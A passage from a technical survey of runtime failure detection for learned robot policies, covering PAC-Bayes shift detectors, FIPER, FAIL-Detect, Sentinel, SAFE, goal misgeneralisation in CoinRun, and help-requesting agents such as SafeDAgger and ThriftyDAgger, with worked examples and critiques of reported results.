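The expected costs are unknown, so Farid and colleagues use a theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a learned policy can do on new cases than on its training cases. They start with a probability distribution over policies, adjust it using m training environments and draw one policy π from the result. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its expected cost in training conditions is no higher than

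L = average training cost + √{[D + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m)}

D measures how far training moved the distribution from its starting point. With 10,000 training environments and δ = 0.01, the added margin is at least 0.03.

The robot then makes n runs in the new environments, with an average cost of c. If c is above L, the p-value, which is the chance of an average this high if the new environments were no harder than the old ones, is at most

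exp[−2n(c − L)²]

Suppose L is 0.10 and the robot fails to grasp any of three new objects. Then c is 1 and the p-value is at most exp(−2 × 3 × 0.9²) = 0.008. This is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the detector signals a harmful shift. The calculation is valid only if L is correct, and there is a small chance δ that L is wrong.

An alternative detector subtracts a further margin for the small number of new runs and declares a shift if

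c − √{ln(1/δ′) / (2n)} − L > 0

The detector's chance of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′, and the designer chooses both numbers. An opposite test checks whether the new environments are no harder than the old ones. If neither test is conclusive, the detector returns "unknown". The guarantees limit only how often the detector gives a wrong verdict, so a detector that always returned "unknown" would also satisfy them.

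### Mugs, bowls and wind

In the grasping experiment, a policy used one overhead depth image to choose how a robot arm should pick up an object. Farid and colleagues trained it in simulation on 500 mugs and reported a limit L of 0.10. (The formula above gives at least 0.14, so the reported limit may come from a tighter version of the theorem.) When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the detectors signalled a shift after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm, but they raised no alarm for mugs like those in training. Placing real mugs over a wider area caused more failed grasps, and the detectors raised an alarm when the positions varied over half a metre.

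In the other experiment, a drone chose among recorded manoeuvres to fly past obstacles. The cost of a flight depended on d, its smallest distance from an obstacle, and on a safety distance s:

cost = max(0, 1 − d/s)

With a safety distance of 500 mm, a drone that passes 250 mm from an obstacle gets a penalty of 0.5. Near misses therefore count as evidence, so the detector can raise an alarm without a crash.

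Farid and colleagues tested a harmless shift by changing the number and positions of the obstacles while keeping the expected cost almost the same. They drew many sets of ten environments and checked how often each detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | Sets flagged as out-of-distribution |
|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 100% |
| Maximum logit | 98.6% |
| Cost-based detectors | 0.1% |

The softmax baseline and the maximum logit also raised alarms in easier environments, where the drone did better than in training. But they flagged slightly harder environments more often than the cost-based detectors did. Those detectors have a low false alarm rate partly because they raise an alarm only when the evidence is clear. In ten real flights through narrower gaps, their upper limit on the p-value was 0.19, too high to raise an alarm.

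Farid and colleagues pointed a fan at the real drone to test a shift that the input did not show. The policy received only a depth image of the obstacles, so the wind changed the result of a manoeuvre without changing the image. As in the example of the swapped bins, no score computed from the input or the policy's output could have revealed the wind. The cost rose with the wind, and both cost-based detectors raised an alarm at the highest wind speed, about 5 metres per second.

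### Learning from failures that have already happened

The cost-based method is reliable because it waits for the outcome, which is also its main drawback. The detector can warn about later runs but can't prevent the failure it learns from. This is unacceptable in driving, where learning from three failures means three car crashes rather than three dropped bowls.

Mild shifts take much longer to detect. If L is 0.10 and the policy fails in 30% of the new runs, the p-value limit falls below 0.05 only after about 38 runs, including 11 failures. The robot must also measure its cost. Farid and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a camera or a force sensor can show whether a grasp succeeded. Measuring cost is harder when the harm appears later or somewhere else.

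The guarantee also assumes that the designer fixes the number of runs in advance. If the robot recalculated the p-value after every run and stopped at the first low one, it would have many chances to raise a false alarm. Farid and colleagues leave environments that arrive one at a time to future work. They also suggest using predicted costs, which would let a robot raise an alarm before it fails.

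### A failure predictor with guaranteed error rates

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) developed a predictor that can warn of a failure before it happens. It takes the history of the robot's sensor observations as input, so it can use signs that build up over time. For instance, earlier observations can help distinguish two drones that record the same image of an obstacle when only one is moving towards it.

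They use PAC-Bayes theory to train the predictor itself, minimising guaranteed limits on its rates of false alarms and misses. Unlike the cost-based detectors, the predictor can treat the policy as a black box, so an engineer can add it to an existing policy. In tests with a drone and a grasping arm, the limits were close to the observed error rates, and the predictions made the robots safer.

The separate limit on misses matters when failures are rare, because a predictor that never raises an alarm would still have a low overall error rate. To learn and check such a limit, an engineer needs training environments in which the policy fails, and the safest place to collect them is a simulator.

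PAC-Bayes guarantees of this kind hold for new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments. They would cover another room with similar obstacles, but not a room with a fan if none of the training rooms had one. An engineer could test whether the predictor still works there by scoring each run 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, then applying the same kind of statistical test as for the bowls. This would again take several runs, and some of the wrong predictions could be failures that the predictor missed.

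## Telling task failure from harmless novelty in robot manipulation

Farid and colleagues' failure predictor needs recorded failures for training, but some newer monitors for robot arms do not. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor trained only on successful rollouts. It raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and the policy's next actions are also uncertain.

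### Policies that sample their plans

The policies in this research imitate human demonstrations. People often do the same task in different ways, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and a policy that averaged the two paths would hit the obstacle. Generative policies instead learn the range of demonstrated behaviour and draw one plan from it at random, using diffusion or flow matching to turn random noise into a plan in small steps.

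In the FIPER study, each plan covers the next 8 or 16 actions. The robot carries out the first 4 or 8, takes a new camera image and samples a new plan. Because the sampling is random, a monitor can sample many plans for the same image and measure how much they differ.

### Random network distillation

FIPER measures novelty with random network distillation, a technique that researchers first used to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning. An engineer creates a network g with random weights and never changes it. A second network f then learns to reproduce g's outputs on observations from successful rollouts. The novelty score of an observation O is the distance between the two outputs:

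novelty(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

The outputs of g are arbitrary, so f can match them only on inputs similar to those it was trained on. A large distance between the outputs of f and g therefore suggests that the observation is unfamiliar.

Both networks receive features from the policy's own image encoder instead of the raw image. The encoder was trained with the policy, so it tends to discard details that don't affect the robot's actions, such as visual noise. The score worked much less well when Römer and colleagues used raw images. But the encoder doesn't remove every harmless difference, as the medical images with rulers showed for other networks.

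### Entropy of the sampled actions

The second score measures the policy's uncertainty. Each time, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 plans, depending on the task. For each future step, it divides the space around the sampled gripper positions into cells and finds the share of plans that put the gripper in each cell. It then computes the entropy of these shares in bits, using the same formula as for softmax entropy, and adds up the entropies of all the steps.

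The steering ensembles used variance. The following invented example shows why FIPER uses entropy instead. The positions lie along one line, and the cells are 1 cm wide.

| Sampled gripper positions | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Half at −10 cm, half at +10 cm | 100 cm² | 1 bit |
| Spread evenly over eight cells, from −3.5 to +3.5 cm | 5.25 cm² | 3 bits |

In the first row, the policy has two clear options, and either may be fine. In the second, it doesn't clearly favor any action. The first policy has much higher variance but lower entropy. Entropy can still mislead if the demonstrations were erratic, because successful rollouts then have high entropy too, so the threshold has to be higher.

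### The sliding window and the double alarm

A policy can often recover from one strange image, so FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a window of recent steps, where a step is one new plan. The reported results use windows of 25 and 50 steps for the two scores, which is long compared with some of the tasks. In a task with a chair, the longest rollout has 22 steps, so each score is a running total from the start of the rollout.

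The thresholds come from successful rollouts, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each task on a real robot. Scores change as a task proceeds, so the best-performing version has a separate threshold for each step:

threshold at step t = mean score at step t + z × standard deviation at step t

The designer chooses z. If familiar scores follow a normal distribution, for instance, a z of 1.64 should leave about 5% of them above the threshold. If the mean at step 20 is 3.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the threshold at that step is about 3.8. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores are above their thresholds at the same step.

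### Five tasks and four groups of rollouts

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. In Sorting, an arm pushes two blocks into boxes of the same colour, and in Stacking it places a block on a target area. The altered versions of these tasks have different block sizes and target positions. In PushT, the robot pushes a T-shaped object into a marked position, and the altered objects have different proportions. In the real tasks, an arm folds a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushes a chair under a table. The alterations are a moved or twisted rope in the first task and unusual starting positions in the second.

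Each rollout belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether it succeeded and whether the conditions were familiar or altered. The hardest groups to tell apart are successes in altered conditions and failures in familiar ones, because a novelty detector would give the successes higher scores. On average, both of FIPER's scores were clearly higher for the failures, and the gap was wider than for the rival scores. Only the simulated tasks have test rollouts in familiar conditions, so this result does not cover the rope or chair tasks.

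We can use the reported success rates to estimate the counts for the four groups and how well a perfect novelty detector would do. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a monitor catches and the share of successes for which it raises no alarm. A monitor that always raises an alarm scores 0.5.

| Task | Familiar: succeeded / failed | Altered: succeeded / failed | Perfect novelty detector | FIPER |
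|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 89 / 11 | 171 / 129 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 120 / 80 | 216 / 384 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| PushT | 60 / 90 | 44 / 106 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

A perfect novelty detector would predict failure poorly here, for the reasons that Guérin and colleagues found with images. In PushT, the policy failed in 60% of the familiar rollouts, which the detector would not flag, so it would miss nearly half of all failures. On the two real tasks, every test rollout was altered, so the detector would flag them all and score 0.5.

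### FIPER's results

The table gives averages over all five tasks. The clustering detector groups the features from successful rollouts into 64 clusters and measures the distance from a new observation to the nearest cluster.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Failures caught | Successes cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering novelty detector | 0.61 | 99% | 24% |
| FIPER's novelty score alone | 0.67 | 89% | 45% |
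| FIPER's action entropy alone | 0.74 | 92% | 56% |
| FIPER | 0.78 | 91% | 65% |

The clustering detector caught almost every failure because it raised an alarm on most rollouts. With the chair, it raised one at the first step of every rollout, including the successes. But on Stacking it had the best result of any monitor, at 0.75, so the value of a novelty score depends heavily on the task.

Most of FIPER's advantage over action entropy alone comes from the two real tasks, where adding the novelty score raised balanced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.85 for the rope and from 0.80 to 0.96 for the chair. On the simulated tasks, it raised balanced accuracy by 0.01 at most. The real tests had only 40 rollouts, compared with 1,500 in simulation, so the evidence that both scores are necessary is weaker than it appears from the averages. There is stronger evidence that action entropy is more useful than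 novelty, since entropy did better on all three simulated tasks.

Römer and colleagues also tested a version that raises an alarm when either score is high, and they compared the step-by-step threshold with a more cautious one called a conformal band. They set the band by measuring how far the scores of successful rollouts stray from the average at any point in the task, then making it wide enough to contain most of those rollouts from start to finish.

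| Rule and threshold | Failures caught | Successes cleared | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, step-by-step | 91% | 65% | 30% of the time limit |
| Both scores, band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Either score, step-by-step | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| Either score, band | 98% | 18% | 8% |

Both versions of the double alarm have a balanced accuracy of 0.78, but they suit different uses. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts and these rates still apply. The step-by-step version would catch 9 of the 10 failures and interrupt about 32 successful attempts, while the band would catch 7 and interrupt about 14. The extra interruptions may be acceptable for a robot that works next to people. The band is probably the better choice in a warehouse, where a misplaced parcel is rarely dangerous and a person has to check each alarm. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy may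 be too low for an assembly line, where both missed failures and false alarms are costly.

### What the guarantee covers

FIPER mathematically guarantees that the chance of a false alarm during a successful rollout is at most δ, a limit the designer chooses. The guarantee applies only to familiar conditions. It doesn't limit the share of failures the monitor misses, because setting that limit would require recorded failures.

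The guarantee holds for the band and for a constant threshold, but not for the step-by-step threshold that gave the best results. If 5% of successful rollouts exceed the threshold at each step and the steps are independent, 79% of them exceed it at least once in 30 steps. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the actual percentage is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. Strictly, the guarantee also requires separate rollouts for training the novelty score and for setting the thresholds, but the experiments used the same rollouts for both.

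The researchers chose the window lengths and the type of threshold based on results from the same five tasks. They did this for every monitor, so the comparison between monitors is reasonably fair. But an engineer with a new task can't choose them this way without first recording failures, and should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

### FAIL-Detect and the likelihood of an observation

FIPER builds on FAIL-Detect, a method that Xu, Nguyen and colleagues presented in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and that also learns only from successes. They reason that imitation learning trains only on successful demonstrations, so a failed attempt must be out-of-distribution. But a successful attempt can also be unlike the demonstrations.

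Their best score comes from a network that learns to turn familiar observations into random noise. It converts each observation O into a list of numbers Z(O), which for familiar observations resembles a sample from a standard normal distribution. The score is the squared length of that list:

score(O) = ‖Z(O)‖²

A high score means Z(O) would be an unlikely sample, so the observation is probably unfamiliar. The score doesn't depend on the robot's planned actions.

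Xu and colleagues compared this score with eight others on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. In simulation, they created an altered condition by raising the camera 10 cm during the attempt. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These averages use whichever score did best in each test, so any single score would average lower. The likelihood score was among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation. Its alarms often coincided with visible events, such as a part slipping out of the gripper.

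Harmless novelty caused false alarms on the real robots. When the researchers set thresholds using successes in familiar conditions and then crumpled the towel or changed its colour, most of the scores did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful attempt. Thresholds set using successes in the altered conditions worked better, but an engineer would have to collect new successes for every change.

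Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes should perhaps count as failures, because the robot was slow or jerky. This is reasonable if smooth movement is part of the task. But researchers have to define failure before the test, because otherwise they could relabel any false alarm as correct afterwards.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports weaker results for the likelihood score. Over those five tasks, the score flagged 55% of failures and left 84% of successes unflagged, although Römer and colleagues used their own version of it.

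### Sentinel and the consistency of plans

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides failures into two types and uses a different detector for each. In an erratic failure, the policy's planned actions are inconsistent from one moment to the next. In a task progression failure, the policy acts consistently but doesn't complete the task, for example because the robot stalls or puts an object in the wrong place. The paper's monitor, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either detector does.

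The detector for erratic failures, called STAC, compares successive plans. Suppose each plan contains 16 actions and the robot carries out 8 before making a new one. The last 8 actions of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one then cover the same period. STAC draws many samples of both plans, measures the distance between their distributions over this shared period, and adds up these distances over the rollout. A policy that plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again soon gets a high total.

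In one simulated task, two mobile robots close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of other sizes. The table shows the share of failures that were flagged and the share of successes that were not.

| Monitor | Familiar boxes: caught / cleared | Altered boxes: caught / cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the policy's features | 25% / 98% | 100% / 0% |
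| STAC | 100% / 94% | 99% / 93% |
| Sentinel | 100% / 86% | 100% / 90% |

The novelty detector flagged every rollout with an altered box, whether it succeeded or failed, and missed most failures with familiar boxes. Two other novelty detectors, which used features from general image models, also flagged every altered rollout. In PushT, however, novelty predicted failure well. Agia and colleagues attribute this to the task, in which unfamiliar observations happened to coincide with failure.

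STAC was much weaker when the policy failed consistently. It caught only 44% of failures in tests where most were task progression failures. Sentinel's second detector is a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. It receives a description of the task, the time limit and a video of the attempt so far, and judges whether the robot is making progress. With both detectors, Sentinel caught 93% of these failures, while the false alarm rate rose by 7%. GPT-4o, one of the models in the study, reported a failure in every rollout when it received a single image instead of the video. It also took 14 seconds on average to answer, which may be acceptable for a robot that has stalled but not for one about to hit something.

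Sentinel raises an alarm when either of its two detectors does. The detectors catch different failures and raise few false alarms, so using both this way catches more failures while adding few false alarms. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high. Each score catches most failures but raises many false alarms, so requiring both removes some of the false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) keeps Sentinel's division between erratic failures and task progression failures.

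### Rollout length as a hidden clue

Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 0.90 for STAC on PushT, while Römer and colleagues report 0.71 on rollouts from the same published collection. The results probably differ because Römer and colleagues replaced STAC's running total with a sliding window.

A running total grows with every step. A successful rollout ends when the task is complete, but a failed one usually continues until time runs out, so its total is higher even if the policy is no less consistent at any one step. When Römer and colleagues compared the two methods, running totals could increase accuracy but gave much later warnings. They also worked best on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes. A timer that raised an alarm whenever an attempt took unusually long would catch some of the same failures. A study that compares monitors should therefore include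 a timer, as some studies of language models include predictors that use only prompt length.

### SAFE and failures on unseen tasks

FIPER, FAIL-Detect and STAC all need successful rollouts of the task they will monitor. This is impractical for a vision-language-action model, a single policy that follows written instructions and can attempt many tasks. *SAFE* (2025) presents a monitor for such policies. It estimates the likelihood of failure from the policy's internal features.

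SAFE is an error predictor, like ConfidNet for image classifiers. It trains on successful and failed rollouts of several tasks, then monitors the policy on tasks for which it has seen no rollouts. This works only if some features indicate failure in the same way across tasks. *SAFE* reports that its detector generalised to unseen tasks in tests with several policies, in simulation and on real robots.

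| Method | Signal | Examples it needs | Use on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Novelty of observations and entropy of actions | Successes | Needs successes on that task |
| FAIL-Detect | Likelihood of observations | Successes | Needs successes on that task |
| Sentinel | Consistency of plans and progress on video | Successes and a description of the task | STAC needs successes, the vision-language model only a description |
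| SAFE | Internal features of the policy | Successes and failures on several tasks | Designed to work without new rollouts |

The best choice depends on which examples are easy to collect. A factory with one robot and one task can record 50 successes in an afternoon, but may not want to cause failures. A company that trains a general-purpose policy will record many failures while testing it, and can't collect successes for every task a customer might request. But failures on a few tasks may not include the kind that matters on a new one. SAFE and other error predictors share this weakness.

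### World models that separate known failures from anomalies

The right response can also depend on the type of failure. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a robot that reads gauges at industrial sites, described in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*. The robot's camera may have a poor view of a gauge for a familiar reason, such as a pipe blocking it, or because of a condition absent from the training data, such as glare.

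The monitor uses two world models, networks that predict the next video frame from the current one. One was trained on successful inspections and the other on known failures. A video does not fit a model if the model's prediction error on it exceeds that model's threshold.

| Fits the success model | Fits the failure model | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Success |
| No | Yes | Known failure |
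| No | No | Anomaly |

The rule does not classify a video that fits both models. After a known failure, the robot records the gauge and returns to it later. If the image is anomalous because the gauge is distant and blurred, the robot zooms in with the camera and tries again.

Ho and colleagues tested the monitor on 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 anomalies. When they set each threshold at the 90th percentile of scores from its own type of video, the monitor classified about 91% of each group correctly. At the 95th percentile, it classified 76% of successes, 89% of known failures and 77% of anomalies correctly, so its accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. A reconstruction score that compared pixels instead of internal features classified only about half of the known failures and anomalies correctly at the 90th percentile.

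These results give little evidence about how the monitor handles harmless novelty. The researchers defined an anomaly as a condition in which the robot can't get a reading, so the test contained no unfamiliar videos in which the inspection succeeded. A video of a gauge with a new design might fit neither model, and the monitor would then flag it as an anomaly even if the robot could read the gauge. A person also controlled the robot remotely, so the study didn't monitor a learned policy.

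### What observations and actions each reveal

The following invented cases show where the two kinds of signal differ. An arm has to put a cup on a shelf.

| Case | Novelty of observations | Entropy of actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shelf is a new colour, and the policy acts as usual | High | Low | Success |
| The cup slips, and the policy has no clear plan for picking it up | High | High | Failure |
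| Everything looks normal, but the policy can't settle on a grip | Low | High | Failure |
| The shelf is a new colour, and the policy confidently puts the cup on the table | High | Low | Failure |

A policy's actions show whether it can handle something new, as in the first two cases, and can also show hesitation in a familiar scene, as in the third. FIPER classifies the first two cases correctly but misses the third, unless the failure later leads to unfamiliar observations, as it did with the faulty driving policies.

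The first and last cases have the same two scores but opposite outcomes, so no rule that uses only these scores can separate them. Camera images of the failure show the cup in the wrong place, but a novelty score doesn't measure whether a scene matches the goal. Observations can reveal confident failures that action entropy misses, but only if the monitor compares those observations with the goal, which is why Sentinel gives its vision-language model a description of the task.

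FIPER caught 91% of failures without any such comparison. Confident failures may have been rare in its tasks, or the policy may have become uncertain soon after its mistake. The high rate is also partly due to a sensitive threshold. On PushT, where a typical failure leaves the object stuck at the wrong angle, FIPER caught 98% of failures but also flagged 56% of successes.

Camera images may also not show the cause of a failure until it is too late to prevent it. When Römer and colleagues twisted the rope about its own axis, the first images looked normal, but the twist changed how the rope bent. This became visible only after the robot had put down one end and the rope had started to spring back. Xu and colleagues suggest using sound or touch data in monitors. A touch sensor might detect such a twist while the robot is still holding the rope.

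## Agents that ask a mentor for help

A policy can also fail confidently because it learned the wrong goal in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple video game. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used the same game to test whether such an agent does better when it can ask a mentor for help, and whether it asks in time.

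### Running right instead of fetching the coin

CoinRun comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward, and the level ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on as many as needed.

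During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that fetches the coin and one that just runs to the end earn the same reward, and the agent can't learn the difference from the reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, their agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in new conditions but earns little reward because it acts as if it had a different goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, such as getting stuck or dying, and consider it potentially more dangerous because a skilled agent can do more harm than a clumsy one.

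A character that runs right often hits the coin by accident, so much of the problem doesn't show up in the success rate. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59% of the altered levels, and a baseline agent got it in 56%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps a great deal. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels placed the coin randomly. But an engineer has to know which feature to vary, and a monitor is meant for cases that nobody anticipated.

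The moved coin is hard to detect with either novelty scores or confidence scores. Everything in the scene, including the coin, appeared in training, and only the coin's position is new. The coin also covers very few pixels, while the background, the ground and the monsters change from level to level. If the agent has learned to run to the right, it will be as confident in its next action with a coin on the ledge above as without one.

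### When the CoinRun agent asked

Trinh and colleagues trained one agent with the coin always at the right and another, the mentor, with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor's action replaced the first agent's for one step. Each experiment used 1,000 altered levels.

Five of the rules for asking used the agent's confidence, measured by the highest action probability, the highest logit, the probability of the sampled action, the logit of the sampled action, or the entropy of all the action probabilities. Each threshold was a percentile of the agent's confidence on training levels. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asked for help when its confidence was lower than on 80% of training steps.

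Trinh and colleagues did not set a penalty for asking for help, because how much a mentor's time is worth varies so much between uses. Instead, they varied the thresholds and compared the average reward under different rules when the agent asked for help on the same share of steps.

The moved coin seems to have had little effect on the agent's confidence. With the threshold set at the 20th percentile, the agent asked for help on close to 20% of steps in the altered levels, and the other percentiles matched in the same way. If the coin had made the agent hesitate for long, it would have asked more often.

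The agent earned more with each of the five rules than without help, even when it asked very rarely, and no rule was significantly better than the others. But it rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Most requests came at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. In training, a level ended when the agent reached the coin beside that wall, so by passing the coin the agent had put itself in an unfamiliar situation, as the faulty driving policies did.

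Trinh and colleagues then tried a novelty detector, Deep SVDD, which learns to map training observations into the smallest sphere it can and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. It did barely better than the confidence rules with the raw image and clearly better with the agent's internal features. Even then, its requests for help had no visible connection to the appearance of the coin.

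An agent that asked at random did significantly better than agents using the confidence rules and about as well as one using the novelty detector. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the mistake. An agent that asks at random on 20% of steps and spends ten steps near the coin has an 89% chance of asking at least once there. An agent that concentrates its requests at the wall has almost no chance of asking near the coin.

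Trinh and colleagues trained two rules for asking with reinforcement learning on the altered levels, to find out how much better a rule could be. An engineer couldn't do this in practice, because the new conditions aren't available in advance. Both rules far outperformed everything else, including the mentor playing alone.

| Input to the trained rule | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
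|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

With the rule that used the image, the agent asked for help when the coin appeared, but with the rule that used the agent's features, it asked near ledges, wherever the coin was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features don't represent the coin at all, because it never mattered separately for reward. This evidence is indirect, and training a probe to locate the coin from the features would test the conclusion more directly. If Trinh and colleagues are right, no score computed from those features can detect that the coin has moved.

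The second rule also shows that a monitor can ask for help at useful moments without detecting what has changed. Coins in the altered levels were often on ledges, where the mentor's choice of jump could decide whether the agent got the coin.

### YRC-Bench and the gap to a trained rule

The same four researchers extended the comparison to 19 environments in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), has three navigation tasks on a grid, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The test versions have larger grids, harder levels, or objects with new shapes and colours. CoinRun is one of the games, but here the shift is from easy to hard levels, so it mainly tests skill rather than whether the policy learned the wrong goal.

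Each request for help subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward, equal to a share α of the mentor's average reward per step. Suppose the mentor earns 10 in 100 steps, or 0.1 per step. With α = 0.5, each request subtracts 0.05, so 20 requests subtract 1 from the possible 10. Danesh and colleagues tested each rule at several values of α and scored it by the area under the resulting curve.

The agent has no access to the mentor or the test tasks before the test, which makes it hard to choose a threshold for asking for help. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the test on the training tasks, with the trained agent standing in for the mentor and an undertrained version of it standing in for the agent. They then use the threshold that earns the most reward. The undertrained version should perform about as badly as the trained agent will in the new conditions, so the method requires a rough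 idea of how badly that will be.

The study compared 23 methods, and none was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, at a frequency chosen in the rehearsal, again beat more elaborate rules in several environments. Rules based on the agent's logits clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. That result is weak evidence about novelty detection in general, because Deep SVDD was the only novelty detector in the study and ran with default settings.

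As an upper reference point, Danesh and colleagues trained rules by reinforcement learning with access to the mentor and the test tasks. On a task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest of these rules scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best practical method. On the other four robot tasks, the trained rules did at least 21% to 40% better. Simple rules came close to the trained ones in three environments, including a grid with lava, where the deadly squares separate safe moves from uncertain ones.

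Better thresholds would not close most of the gap. When Danesh and colleagues chose each threshold using the real test conditions, scores hardly changed in most environments. When they replaced the rules with trained ones, scores rose substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 environments, the trained rules did better with raw observations than with the agent's features alone. This is consistent with an agent's features leaving out much of what a monitor needs.

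### SafeDAgger and predicted disagreement

A monitor can learn from a mentor's actions if it has access to them during training. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built an early version called SafeDAgger for a simulated car. A driving network imitates a mentor, which in their tests was a program with full information about the road. A second network predicts whether the two would steer differently:

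disagreement = (network's steering angle − mentor's steering angle)²

Steering angles range from −1 to 1. The mentor takes over when the second network predicts a disagreement above 0.0025, which corresponds to a difference of 0.05. About 22% of the training images were above this limit at first.

With this monitor, a driving network trained only on recorded examples completed all its test laps. The mentor drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. Zhang and Cho then added the images the monitor had flagged to the training data and repeated the process. After three rounds, the network could drive the test tracks without help. The monitor mostly flagged images with other cars or the start of a sharp bend, which are difficult but not necessarily unfamiliar situations.

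Predicting disagreement with the mentor has an advantage over predicting failure, because a mentor who would do the same thing can't help. But disagreement can be harmless. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ThriftyDAgger* that a robot arm can follow many paths through empty space but has to be precise when it is about to grasp an object. A small disagreement just before a grasp may therefore cause a failure, while a large one in empty space may not matter.

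### ThriftyDAgger and its two tests

ThriftyDAgger calls a person if a situation is novel or if the robot is likely to fail. For novelty, Hoque and colleagues train five versions of the policy on different samples of the demonstrations and measure how much their actions vary. For the chance of failure, they train a network Q that estimates the probability of reaching the goal from state s after action a, with a slight discount for later success:

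risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

The risk test is for bottlenecks, such as lowering a ring over a peg, where small errors ruin the attempt. These appear in every demonstration, so they are not novel. The novelty test covers situations unlike Q's training data, where Q's estimate can't be trusted. This is a practical answer to the objection that error predictors fail on unfamiliar inputs.

The supervisor sets a target rate for calls, for example 1% of steps. The program collects the scores of all states the robot has visited and sets each threshold so that 1% of the scores exceed it. Either test can trigger a call, so the total can approach twice the target. In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, novelty triggered a call on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

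The budget limits how many times the robot can call for help, but not how long each call lasts. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to the person's and the risk is below its median, so that one long intervention replaces several short ones. In the peg task, the person controlled 42% of the training steps.

Hoque and colleagues removed each test in turn. The table gives the share of training steps under human control in the peg task, calculated from their totals, and the number of successes after training.

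| Rule for calling | Human control | Peg, robot alone | Peg, with help | Block stacking, robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 42% | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 52 of 100 |
| Risk only | 26% | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 100 |
| Novelty only | 9% | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 31 of 100 |
| SafeDAgger | 15% | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 3 of 100 |
| Person decides | 17% | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 56 of 100 |

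Both tests contributed, but the comparison also favours the full version because it collected the most human actions to learn from. The amount of human data doesn't explain everything, since the risk-only version had almost three times as much human control as the novelty-only version and did no better. With help available, the risk-only robot failed eight of 20 attempts and called for help 12 times, while the full version failed none and called 27 times. A risk estimate that is too optimistic in unfamiliar states would produce this pattern. The gap between 18 and 20 successes is too small to mean much.

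Fewer calls also helped the human supervisors. Ten participants supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots called for help about 8 times and completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 22 calls and 3.0 tasks with SafeDAgger. Participants also found almost twice as many matching cards with ThriftyDAgger. Some felt that SafeDAgger kept calling them in very similar situations.

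### Ten requests in a hundred steps

Neither novelty nor risk measures how much the mentor can improve the result. A hypothetical delivery robot takes 100 steps and may ask for help on ten of them. Every error is equally harmful.

| Situation | Steps | Novelty | Errors alone | Errors with the mentor | Errors prevented by ten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly painted corridor | 10 | High | 2% | 1% | 0.1 |
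| Door numbers that nobody can read | 10 | Low | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Narrow doorways | 10 | Medium | 30% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Ordinary corridor | 70 | Low | 1% | 1% | 0 |

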